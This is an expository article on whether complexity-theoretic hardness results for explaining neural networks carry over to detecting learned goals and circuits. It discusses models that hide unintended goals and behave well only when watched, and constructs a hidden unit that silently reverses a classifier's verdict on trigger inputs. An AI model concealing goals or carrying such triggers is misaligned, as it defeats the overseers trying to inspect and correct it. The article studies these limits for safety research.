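# Do hardness results about explaining neural networks apply to questions about learned goals?

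## What the hardness theorems say and what safety research asks

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In recent years complexity theorists have applied it to the task of explaining why a trained model gave a particular output. Their best-known results are hardness theorems, which show that no efficient algorithm can find certain kinds of explanation for every neural network, provided that a widely believed conjecture about computation holds.

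AI safety researchers also want explanations of neural networks, but they want them in order to find out what goals a network has learned. Training automatically adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Training rewards one objective, but the trained model may pursue another. The objective a trained model pursues is called a learned goal. Safety researchers worry, for example, about a model that has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well only while they are watching. Theorems proving that it is intractable to explain a network may also imply that it is intractable to find the network's goals, depending on exactly what the theorems are about.

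### Two kinds of question

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers. An author whose paper is rejected might ask which features forced the decision. The editor might reply that the paper was more than 10 pages long in a font smaller than 11 point, and that nothing else about it mattered. This reply is an input-feature explanation, which explains one decision in terms of parts of the input.

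A safety researcher asks instead whether a language model is pursuing an aim that it hides. No single output can settle this, because a model with a hidden aim may give the same output as a model without one. The question also covers how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. On many accounts, it is also about the model's internal units, directions, circuits and representations, which makes it partly a mechanistic question.

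The two questions also differ in how precisely they can be stated. The author's question can be stated as a query, a computational problem with defined inputs (a model and a paper) and a defined answer (a set of features). The safety researcher's question becomes a query only once someone has defined what counts as an aim and what counts as hiding it, and competing definitions of a goal lead to different queries. Until those terms are defined, complexity theory cannot be used to prove that the question is hard or that it is easy.

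### Classes, reductions and small examples

The simplest sort of query is a decision problem, a yes-or-no question that can be asked about inputs of any length, such as whether a road map connects two given towns. Complexity theorists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of the input, usually in the worst case, meaning for the hardest input of each length. A worst-case theorem doesn't show how common the hard inputs are.

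P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input length. The road-map question is in P. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three true-or-false variables. The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. A given assignment is quick to check, but finding one that works can be hard because $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

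coNP is the mirror image of NP: here the no-answers have short proofs. "Is this formula true under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, because one failing assignment proves a "no". The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems with a choice and a reply. Take a formula with red and blue variables. Can someone set the red variables so that the formula comes out true whatever values the blue ones take? A proposed setting of the red variables is no longer a proof that a computer can check quickly, since the check is itself a coNP question. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems, for example how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting can be hard even where deciding is easy: a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a formula with two variables per clause has a satisfying assignment, but nobody knows an efficient way to count them.

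These problems are connected by reductions, which are efficient translations of one problem into another. Suppose a party has $n$ guests, and the host looks for $k$ guests who are all strangers to one another. Such a group exists exactly when the other $n-k$ guests include at least one member of every acquainted pair. An algorithm that finds these covering groups therefore also finds groups of strangers, so the covering problem is at least as hard as the strangers problem. To show that a new problem is hard, a theorist translates an old hard problem into the new one, not the reverse. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so translating 3-SAT into a new problem is enough to prove that the new problem is NP-hard.

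Parameterized complexity takes into account that part of the input may always be small, which NP-hardness does not. Barceló and colleagues explain it with two NP-complete problems on graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find at most $k$ nodes that touch every edge. An algorithm does this in about $2^k$ steps times the size of the graph, or some six million steps for $k = 10$ and a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges. In Clique, the task is to find $k$ nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of 10 nodes out of 1,000 takes about $10^{23}$ attempts, and in all known algorithms for Clique the exponent of the graph size grows with $k$. Vertex Cover is called fixed-parameter tractable, and the class of such problems is called FPT. Clique is complete for a class called W[1]. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique in the sense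 that, if FPT and W[1] differ, it stays hard even when the chosen parameter is small. Reductions between parameterized problems have to keep the parameter small. The party translation does not, because it turns a search for 10 strangers among 1,000 guests into a search for a covering group of 990.

### Four queries about a classifier

Barceló and colleagues wanted to formalize widely held but informal claims such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks". They define a model as a Boolean function $M:\{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$, which takes $n$ yes-or-no features and returns a yes-or-no answer. An instance is one complete list of feature values. A partial instance leaves some values open, and its completions are all the instances that can be made by filling them in.

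A toy version of the journal's classifier uses three features: whether a submission is too long, whether its font is too small, and whether it cites nothing from the journal. The classifier rejects any submission that is both too long and in too small a font, and any that cites nothing from the journal. Suppose it rejects a submission that is too long and in too small a font but does cite the journal. The paper's four queries about this rejection are as follows.

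- Minimum change required: can a change to at most $k$ features flip the verdict? Here one is enough, since shortening the paper gets it accepted.
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most $k$ features whose values alone force the verdict? Length and font together force the rejection and neither does so alone, so the answer is yes for $k = 2$ and no for $k = 1$.
- Check sufficient reason: does a set of features that someone has already proposed force the verdict?
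- Count completions: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a given verdict? With only the excessive length fixed, three of the four completions end in rejection.

With three features, we can answer every question from a table of eight rows. With 300 features, the table would have about $10^{90}$ rows, so an algorithm has to exploit the model's structure. How far it can do so depends on the type of model, and Barceló and colleagues compare three. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which no path tests the same feature twice; decision trees are a special case. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network with one or more layers of units between input and output. Each of these units computes a weighted sum and applies the function $\mathrm{relu}(z)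 = \max(0, z)$.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | in P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The easy entries have simple algorithms. For a perceptron, the algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each supports the verdict and flips the top $k$. If that doesn't change the verdict, no other $k$ flips will. For a decision diagram, the algorithm works up from the leaves and records at each node the fewest flips that lead to the opposite verdict.

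The hard entries in the last column are all hard for the same reason: multilayer perceptrons can simulate any Boolean circuit, a wiring of AND, OR and NOT gates. On inputs of 0 and 1, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ computes NOT, and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + \dots + x_m - (m-1))$ computes AND, because the sum exceeds $m-1$ only when every input is 1. OR can be built from these two. Replacing each gate with the corresponding units turns any formula, in polynomial time, into a network that outputs 1 on exactly the formula's satisfying assignments.

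A fast algorithm for checking sufficient reasons would then decide 3-SAT. We translate the formula into a network and run it on any assignment, such as all zeros. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable. If the output is 0, we check whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the network outputs 0 on every input, which means that no satisfying assignment exists. The reduction for count completions is more direct, because with no features fixed the query counts satisfying assignments. For minimum change required, Barceló and colleagues reduce from Vertex Cover, and for minimum sufficient reason they reduce from a problem about shortest logical conditions that was already known to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

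All four queries are local in the usual sense because each concerns one particular input or one partial input. Their difficulty still comes from the other inputs. Running a network on a single paper is quick, but the claim that certain features force the verdict covers every paper that shares them, and there may be an enormous number of such papers.

Depth makes little difference to the results in the table, because the problems are already hard for networks with a small fixed number of layers. To distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, the paper uses W(Maj), a parameterized hierarchy of complexity classes built on majority gates. Assuming the levels of this hierarchy are all distinct, the minimum change required problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, when the weights have few digits.

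### How much the framework covers

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a query, if the query has lower complexity for that class. They present their work as a study of how far this formal notion agrees with folk wisdom about interpretability, which is subjective, and do not claim that it is the right notion. They add that the ranking depends on the queries chosen, and that their analysis covers only the worst case and leaves out global questions about what a model has learned overall, though they expect the framework to extend to such questions.

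The table supports this caution, because it shows that a query can be hard even for a model that people understand quite well. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, which people usually consider readable, but in P for perceptrons. Counting completions, by contrast, is efficient for decision diagrams but not for perceptrons. An efficient algorithm can still approximate the count for a perceptron as closely as one likes, which is impossible for multilayer perceptrons under standard assumptions.

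A more important limit for questions about learned goals is that this framework treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function have the same minimum sufficient reasons, minimum changes and counts, even if their internals differ. Differences in their weights can affect how long an algorithm takes to find these answers, but they don't change the answers. A mechanistic question can have different answers for the two networks, so the table does not classify mechanistic questions. Showing that they are hard requires a separate query and reduction.

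Computing an explanation is no easier in general when the guarantee is relaxed from certainty to a probability. A $\delta$-relevant set is a set of features that keeps the verdict the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features take random values, so setting $\delta$ to 0.95 gives a 95 per cent guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues studied this query in 2021, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) both report that the problem is hard for NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, the class of problems that an NP-style search could solve if it had instant answers to majority questions such as "do more than half of all assignments satisfy this formula?" *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* also gives a polynomial-time method for decision trees, but it relaxes the definition further.

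### What "hard" rests on in December 2026

A reduction does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Checking a sufficient reason in a multilayer perceptron is at least as hard as 3-SAT (with yes and no answers swapped), however hard 3-SAT turns out to be. Concluding that no efficient algorithm exists does require a conjecture, and one of the commonly used conjectures turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

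The P versus NP problem is still open, most researchers still expect the classes to differ, and every NP-hardness result about explanations still stands. The same goes for the coNP-, $\Sigma_2^p$- and #P-complete entries in the table, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give P = NP.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999, and it has since been refuted. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, so it would allow one that takes, say, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. ETH made the stronger claim that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that beats this bound for every $c > 0$. Anthropic published its own refutation within a day or so. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an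 internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof a month later.

Lance Fortnow set out the consequences two days after the announcement, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a long-running blog about the field. For every fixed $k$, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with $n$ variables, $m$ clauses and at most $k$ variables per clause is satisfiable, and even counts the solutions, in time

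$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is all that a refutation needs. It also brings down the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a sharper conjecture that implies ETH. Fortnow's examples of results that lose their support are these:

- that Clique on a graph with $n$ nodes needs time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$;
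- that no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$, so that the obvious method of trying all sets of $k$ nodes is essentially the best possible;
- that orthogonal vectors, the problem of finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of $n$, needs close to $n^2$ steps (this one rested on SETH).

These statements are no longer proven, but they may still be true. The algorithm also gives no new results for other NP-complete problems, such as Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

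The new bound also doesn't change what anyone can compute. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the exponent equals $n$ at 65,536 variables and falls to half of $n$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm is even less practical. Using the paper's own parameters, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version attaining the stated bound simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into the memory of any computer.

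The refutation of ETH leaves a slightly weaker lower bound for the explanation queries. Under ETH, the translation from formulas to networks showed that checking a sufficient reason in a network with $n$ features takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which in its modern form states that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The October algorithms are consistent with it, since their exponent is smaller than $n$ by a factor less than any fixed power of $n$. The paper proves a general rule for carrying this bound over to other problems through reductions. Applied to the translation above, the rule shows that under this hypothesis no algorithm can check a sufficient reason in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, even with an extra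 factor polynomial in the size of the network. The October algorithms also do not obviously speed up the check, because writing a network as a 3-SAT formula takes extra variables for every unit, and a model with a few hundred features can have millions of units.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis is itself a conjecture, and recent results give reason to doubt conjectured exponents. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, also appeared in October 2026. It overturned another conjecture that theorists had based lower bounds on. These conjectures all state exactly how slow the best algorithm must be, whereas P ≠ NP does not, which is one reason to distinguish "this query is NP-hard" from "this query takes exponential time".

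### W[1]-hardness after the refutation

W[1]-hardness is in a less comfortable position than NP-hardness, and this matters for theorems about small circuits inside a network, several of which depend on it. P ≠ NP has never been enough for parameterized hardness. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* put it bluntly: the theory has to assume something stronger. The usual assumption is FPT ≠ W[1], which amounts to saying that no algorithm finds cliques of size $k$ in time $f(k)\,n^c$ with a constant $c$ that does not grow with $k$. Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, arranges the conjectures in a chain:

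$$\text{ETH} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{FPT} \neq \text{W[1]} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{P} \neq \text{NP}.$$

ETH was thus a sufficient reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ. The contrapositive of the first arrow is that a collapse of W[1] into FPT would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, an observation Bottesch credits to Rod Downey and Michael Fellows. This counted against a collapse as long as nearly everyone believed that no such algorithm existed. Now that one exists, it no longer does. This last step is an inference from the old implication and the new result, and appears in neither Bottesch's paper nor the refutations. It removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] but is not an argument that the two classes are equal, and nobody has shown that they are.

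Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines the consequences of the October algorithms. They also refute a version of ETH that is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class between FPT and W[1]. M[1] therefore equals FPT, but no known argument shows that W[1] does too. Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many of the lower bounds that used to depend on ETH.

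There are still other reasons to believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. Decades of work on Clique have not removed $k$ from the exponent of the running time, and nobody knows how to replace lucky guesses with systematic computation in general, which is also the main intuition behind P ≠ NP. Szeider has proposed a hypothesis about cliques that contain one node from each row of a $k \times k$ grid, and proved that it implies FPT ≠ W[1]. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to undermine this hypothesis, but it is itself unproven. Eight years before ETH was refuted, Bottesch argued that FPT probably makes up more of W[1] than P does of NP, and that proving FPT ≠ W[1] may be considerably harder than proving P ≠ NP.

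## Moving the hard problem from the output to a hidden unit

One of the simplest mechanistic queries is whether any input makes a given hidden unit fire, meaning that the unit's value is greater than zero. A researcher may want to know this if they suspect that the unit stands for something dangerous.

Engineers ask the same question when they want to shrink a network. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a unit "stably inactive" if its value is zero on every valid input. Engineers can delete such a unit without changing the network's output. To find these units, they compute the largest sum that can reach each one, using mixed-integer programming, a general method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Repeating this computation for every unit becomes too slow in a large network. Unless P = NP, no method can be efficient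 for every network, and the proof uses the same kind of reduction as the proofs that explanation queries are hard.

### From a formula to a network

We start from a 3-SAT formula and build a network with one input, 0 or 1, for each variable. For each clause, let $s$ be the number of its literals that are true. A plain variable $x$ adds $x$ to this sum and a negated variable adds $1-x$. Two ReLU units per clause compute $\mathrm{relu}(s)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(s-1)$, and the value of the clause is their difference:

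$$c = \mathrm{relu}(s) - \mathrm{relu}(s-1).$$

If no literal is true, both terms are 0. If one, two or three literals are true, the difference is $1-0$, $2-1$ or $3-2$. So $c$ is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. For a formula with $m$ clauses, one more unit combines the clause values:

$$h = \mathrm{relu}\big(c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m-1)\big).$$

The sum reaches $m$ only when every clause is satisfied, and then $h = 1$. Otherwise, the sum is at most $m-1$ and $h = 0$.

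Take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃). Its literal sums are

$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3,\qquad s_2 = 2 - x_1 - x_2 + x_3,\qquad s_3 = 2 + x_1 - x_2 - x_3.$$

| Input | Literal sums | Clause values | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | relu(3 − 2) = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | relu(2 − 2) = 0 |

The three clauses rule out one input each, (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), so $h$ fires on the other five of the eight possible inputs. In general, $h$ fires on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has only $2m+1$ units, and a computer can write down its weights in polynomial time.

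### The proof for minimum change

If $h$ is the network's output, this construction is a variant of the one behind the published hardness results. For minimum change required, Barceló and colleagues use the same kind of network but take the formula from Vertex Cover, the problem of finding at most $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph. The formula has a variable for each node and a clause "$x_u$ or $x_v$" for each edge between $u$ and $v$. An assignment selects the nodes whose variables are 1, and it satisfies the formula exactly when those nodes touch every edge.

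They turn this formula into a network and explain its decision on the all-zeros input, where the output is 0 as long as the graph has at least one edge. Flipping a feature to 1 selects the corresponding node. It is therefore possible to change the output with at most $k$ flips exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most $k$ nodes. In a triangle, any single node misses the opposite edge, but any two nodes touch all three edges, so the minimum change is 2 flips.

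In this network, the all-ones input satisfies every clause, so finding an input that changes the verdict is trivial. The problem is hard only because of the budget $k$. A 3-SAT network has negated literals, so no input is sure to work, and finding one that does is hard even without a budget. The query about $h$ has no budget either, so 3-SAT is the more convenient starting point for it.

### A unit with no effect on the output

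Now let $h$ be a hidden unit, and add an output unit that gives $h$ a weight of zero and has a constant term of 1. The network outputs 1 on every input, so all of Barceló's queries become trivial. No change to the input changes the output. Every set of features, including the empty set, is a sufficient reason for the output. With $u$ features left open, all $2^u$ completions give an output of 1. An algorithm can get these answers from the output weights without running the network.

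Deciding whether any input makes $h$ fire is still NP-complete. It is NP-hard because an algorithm that could do this for every network would also decide 3-SAT, through the translation above. It is in NP because an input that makes $h$ fire is a short proof of a yes-answer, and running the network once checks it. A question about a hidden unit can therefore be hard even when every explanation of the output is easy. This argument is worked out here from standard parts, and the papers cited in this section do not state it in this form.

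A question about a hidden unit can also be quick to answer, even in a network whose output is hard to explain. For example, a unit in the first hidden layer applies relu to a single weighted sum of the inputs. To find out whether it ever fires, we set every input with a positive weight to 1 and every other input to 0, which makes the sum as large as possible, and check whether the result is positive.

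Being hidden therefore doesn't make a unit harder or easier to analyse. If we cut away everything above $h$, then $h$ becomes the output of a smaller network, and any question about which inputs make it fire is a question about that network's output. Hardness results for outputs thus carry over to hidden units, provided that the layers below the unit can encode the hard problem.

One layer of ReLU units is enough to make the problem hard for a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations that researchers compute to detect some property, such as whether a sentence is true. The probe need not be part of the network. In the example, a probe can add up all the $\mathrm{relu}(s)$ units, subtract all the $\mathrm{relu}(s-1)$ units and then subtract $m-1$. Its score is positive exactly when the input satisfies the formula, so deciding whether any input gives a positive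 score is NP-complete.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove the same for inputs that can be any real numbers. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, and ask whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. They give each node $i$ an input $x_i$ and compute the score

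$$\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{relu}(x_j - x_i)\big).$$

The bracket equals $|x_i - x_j|$. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the bracket is 1 for edges between the groups and 0 for all other edges, so the score is the total weight between the groups. Allowing other real inputs doesn't avoid the problem, because the score of any input is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the scores of divisions into two groups. It can therefore be positive only if some division has a positive score.

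### When the hidden unit controls the output

One might object that a unit with zero outgoing weight is harmless. That is true, and a glance at the weights is enough to establish it. But a small change to the network gives $h$ control over the output. Let $a$ and $b$ be the 0/1 verdicts of two classifiers inside the same network, and let the output be

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(a - h) + \mathrm{relu}(b + h - 1).$$

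The value of $h$ selects between the two classifiers. When $h = 0$, the second term is zero and $y = a$. When $h = 1$, the first term is zero and $y = b$.

In the journal example, $a$ could be the usual rule for accepting papers and $b$ its opposite. The network then follows the usual rule unless a paper's features satisfy the hidden formula, when it reverses the verdict. Deciding whether any paper can trigger this reversal is again NP-complete, because it is equivalent to deciding whether any input makes $h$ fire. The answer matters to every author who submits a paper, and the weights of $h$ don't determine it.

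The switch also makes the output hard to explain again. For example, with $a$ fixed at 0 and $b$ fixed at 1, $y$ equals $h$. The zero-weight example is useful because it separates the two kinds of difficulty, which usually occur together in a network with a working switch.

### Evaluating an input and searching for one

It is easy to check whether $h$ fires on a given input. One forward pass computes the value of every unit, layer by layer from the input upwards. For $N$ inputs, $N$ forward passes are enough.

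Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse a query of this kind about "gnostic neurons", a term from neuroscience for cells that respond to one concept. The query supplies two sets of inputs, for instance pictures with and without a dog, and asks for at least $k$ units that reach a given threshold on every input in one set and stay below it on every input in the other. A polynomial-time algorithm can answer this query. The paper lists the version that covers all possible inputs as an open problem. A simpler question, whether one given unit stays at zero on every input, is coNP-complete because it is the question about $h$ with yes and no swapped.

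The networks are easy to evaluate because they are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through each layer once. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, show that just simulating the biological circuit models they study is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

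In a feed-forward network, the question about $h$ is hard because of the search for a suitable input. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ candidates, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

A query can also involve a search over parts of the network. Adolfi and colleagues fix a single input and ask whether some circuit of at most $u$ units, run on its own, gives the same output as the whole network. Testing a proposed circuit takes one pass, but a network with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ subsets of units, and the query is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the query combines a search over circuits with a search over inputs and becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

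| Question | What an algorithm has to search | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does $h$ fire on this input? | Nothing | One forward pass |
| Does $h$ fire on any of these $N$ inputs? | A given list | $N$ forward passes |
| Does $h$ fire on any input? | All inputs | NP-complete |
| Do some $u$ units or fewer suffice for the output on this input? | Subsets of units | NP-complete |
| Do some $u$ units or fewer suffice on every input? | Subsets of units, and all inputs for each | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

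The first three rows stay the same if we replace "$h$ fires" with "the output is 1". The hardness of these queries comes from searching over inputs or over subsets of parts, whether the property belongs to the output or to a hidden unit.

The first-layer unit shows that a problem can have a large search space without being hard. The way ReLU units combine removes the shortcut. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translate a network into a logical formula in which every ReLU unit adds a choice between two cases. Either the unit's incoming sum is at most zero and its value is zero, or the sum is positive and its value equals the sum. Without these choices, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs.

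Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the same observation to show that the problem is in NP when inputs are real numbers. They guess which units are on and which are off, rather than guessing the input itself, which may have infinitely many digits. Once this pattern is fixed, every remaining condition is linear, so linear programming can find a matching input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. With 10 ReLU units there are at most 1,024 patterns to try, so the problem is easy for networks with a small fixed number of such units, however many inputs they have.

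### What the reduction uses

The reduction lets us choose the weights freely, allows every input, and requires an exact answer. Dropping any of these conditions could make the question easier, although some natural ways of dropping them do not.

The translation writes the formula into the network's weights, and this works even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a permitted output is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks in which every weight and constant term is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) translates 3-SAT into networks with only one real input and three units per layer, and shows that the corresponding yes-or-no questions are NP-complete or coNP-complete and that the counting question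 is #P-complete. In all these proofs a theorist still picks the weights to suit the formula, which leaves open whether training ever produces such weights.

The choice of permitted inputs needs more care, because the network built above works only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that fractions are allowed and set every input to ½. Every literal is then worth ½, every clause with three literals has $s = 1.5$, and its value is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. So $h$ equals 1 for every such formula, including unsatisfiable ones, and the reduction fails. A well-known earlier proof by Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an additional checking unit, but Sälzer and Lange found that the check lets through every value between 0 and 1. They replace it with

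$$\mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is the distance of $x$ from ½, minus ½. This is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero for every input repairs the proof.

The problem remains hard on every region of real inputs that contains a ball, however small. The score that Froese and colleagues use has no constant terms, so halving an input halves its score. If any input has a positive score, halving it repeatedly gives inputs as close to zero as one likes, all with positive scores. Adding suitable constant terms moves this behaviour from zero to any other point. The problem becomes easy if only a short list of inputs is permitted.

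Having few inputs helps most when each is 0 or 1, since ten such inputs allow only 1,024 combinations, while ten real inputs allow infinitely many. For one hidden layer with $m$ units and $d$ real inputs, Froese and colleagues show that checking at most $2m^{d-1}$ directions is enough. This number is polynomial in $m$ for any fixed $d$ but grows quickly with $d$. For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that deciding whether a three-layer network ever has a non-zero output is W[1]-hard in $d$. The exponent in the running time therefore has to depend on $d$ unless FPT = W[1]. The paper also derives more precise lower bounds on the running time from ETH, but ETH was refuted in October 2026, so that derivation no longer supports them.

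Approximating the maximum of $h$ is no easier than computing it exactly. The maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if not, so an algorithm that estimated it to within any constant factor would decide 3-SAT. The maximum is easier to approximate for a probe that counts satisfied clauses. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so the average score is 7/8 of the total number of clauses. But finding the maximum is the problem MAX-3SAT, which is hard to approximate beyond a certain point. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* extends this limit to narrow networks.

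Another way to give up exactness is to ignore rare exceptions. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and 0/1 inputs, for which deciding exactly whether the output is 0 on every input is NP-hard. Its test only has to distinguish networks that always output 0 from networks that are far from doing so. A network is far if, even after changes to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weights in each layer, it would still output 1 on more than a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. The test picks some input nodes and hidden units at random, reads the weights between them, and checks the resulting small network with an adjusted constant term. The number of weights it reads depends on $\varepsilon$ and the permitted risk of error, but not on the size of the network. That number grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, up to a logarithmic factor, and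 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the $1/\varepsilon^6$ term alone is a million.

Reading weights can reveal things that running the network on random inputs does not. If a formula with 300 variables has one satisfying assignment, $h$ fires on one input in $2^{300}$, and random trials will practically never find it. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their test identifies as far from constant zero, although finding an input with output 1 would take exponentially many random trials.

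However, their guarantee does not extend to sparse networks like those in the 3-SAT reduction. Their networks have no constant terms, so deleting all the first-layer weights makes the output 0 everywhere. If each hidden unit reads only three of the $n$ inputs, this deletion changes a fraction $3/n$ of the entries in that layer. When $n$ is at least $3/\varepsilon$, or 30 inputs for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every such network counts as close to constant zero, and the test may accept it even if some input makes it output 1.

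## Hardness theorems about circuits inside a network

A behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request probably depends on many hidden units at once, so interpretability researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that produces the behaviour. Their working hypothesis is that models implement many of their abilities through small subnetworks. If 50 units out of 100,000 were enough to produce refusals, a researcher could study only those 50.

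The hardness results for input-feature explanations concern sets of features, not sets of units, so Adolfi and colleagues defined circuit queries as separate computational problems and wrote new reductions for them. They also applied their techniques to input features and showed that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Six queries about parts of a network

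In these queries, removing a unit means setting its value to zero. Each query has a local version, about one input or a given list of inputs, and a global version about all possible inputs.

- Sufficient circuit: do some $u$ units or fewer, run on their own, give the same output as the whole network? A researcher who finds such a circuit for a model's refusals can study it in isolation.
- Circuit ablation: does removing some set of at most $u$ units change the output? This is a search for an off switch, for instance for a harmful ability. A variant called clamping fixes the units at some other value instead of zero.
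- Circuit patching: we run the network on an input $y$ and save the value of every unit. Are there $k$ units or fewer such that copying their saved values into a run on any input from a given list makes the network give its output for $y$? If $y$ is a request that the model refuses and the list contains requests that it should refuse but doesn't, these units are a means of steering it.
- Necessary circuit: is there a set of at most $k$ units that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit? Removing the whole set leaves no sufficient circuit intact, which matters to a developer who wants to be sure that no back-up takes over an unwanted behaviour.
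- Circuit robustness: given a set $H$ of units, does the output stay the same whichever $k$ or fewer of them we remove? A developer could ask this about a safeguard that has to survive later changes to the network.
- Gnostic neurons: as in the earlier example of the dog pictures, are there at least $k$ units that tell one list of inputs from another? Units that separate honest from deceptive statements in this way could serve as a warning light, although the query guarantees nothing about statements outside the lists.

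| Query | Given inputs | All possible inputs | Small parameters, given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Ablation and clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | W[2]-hard |
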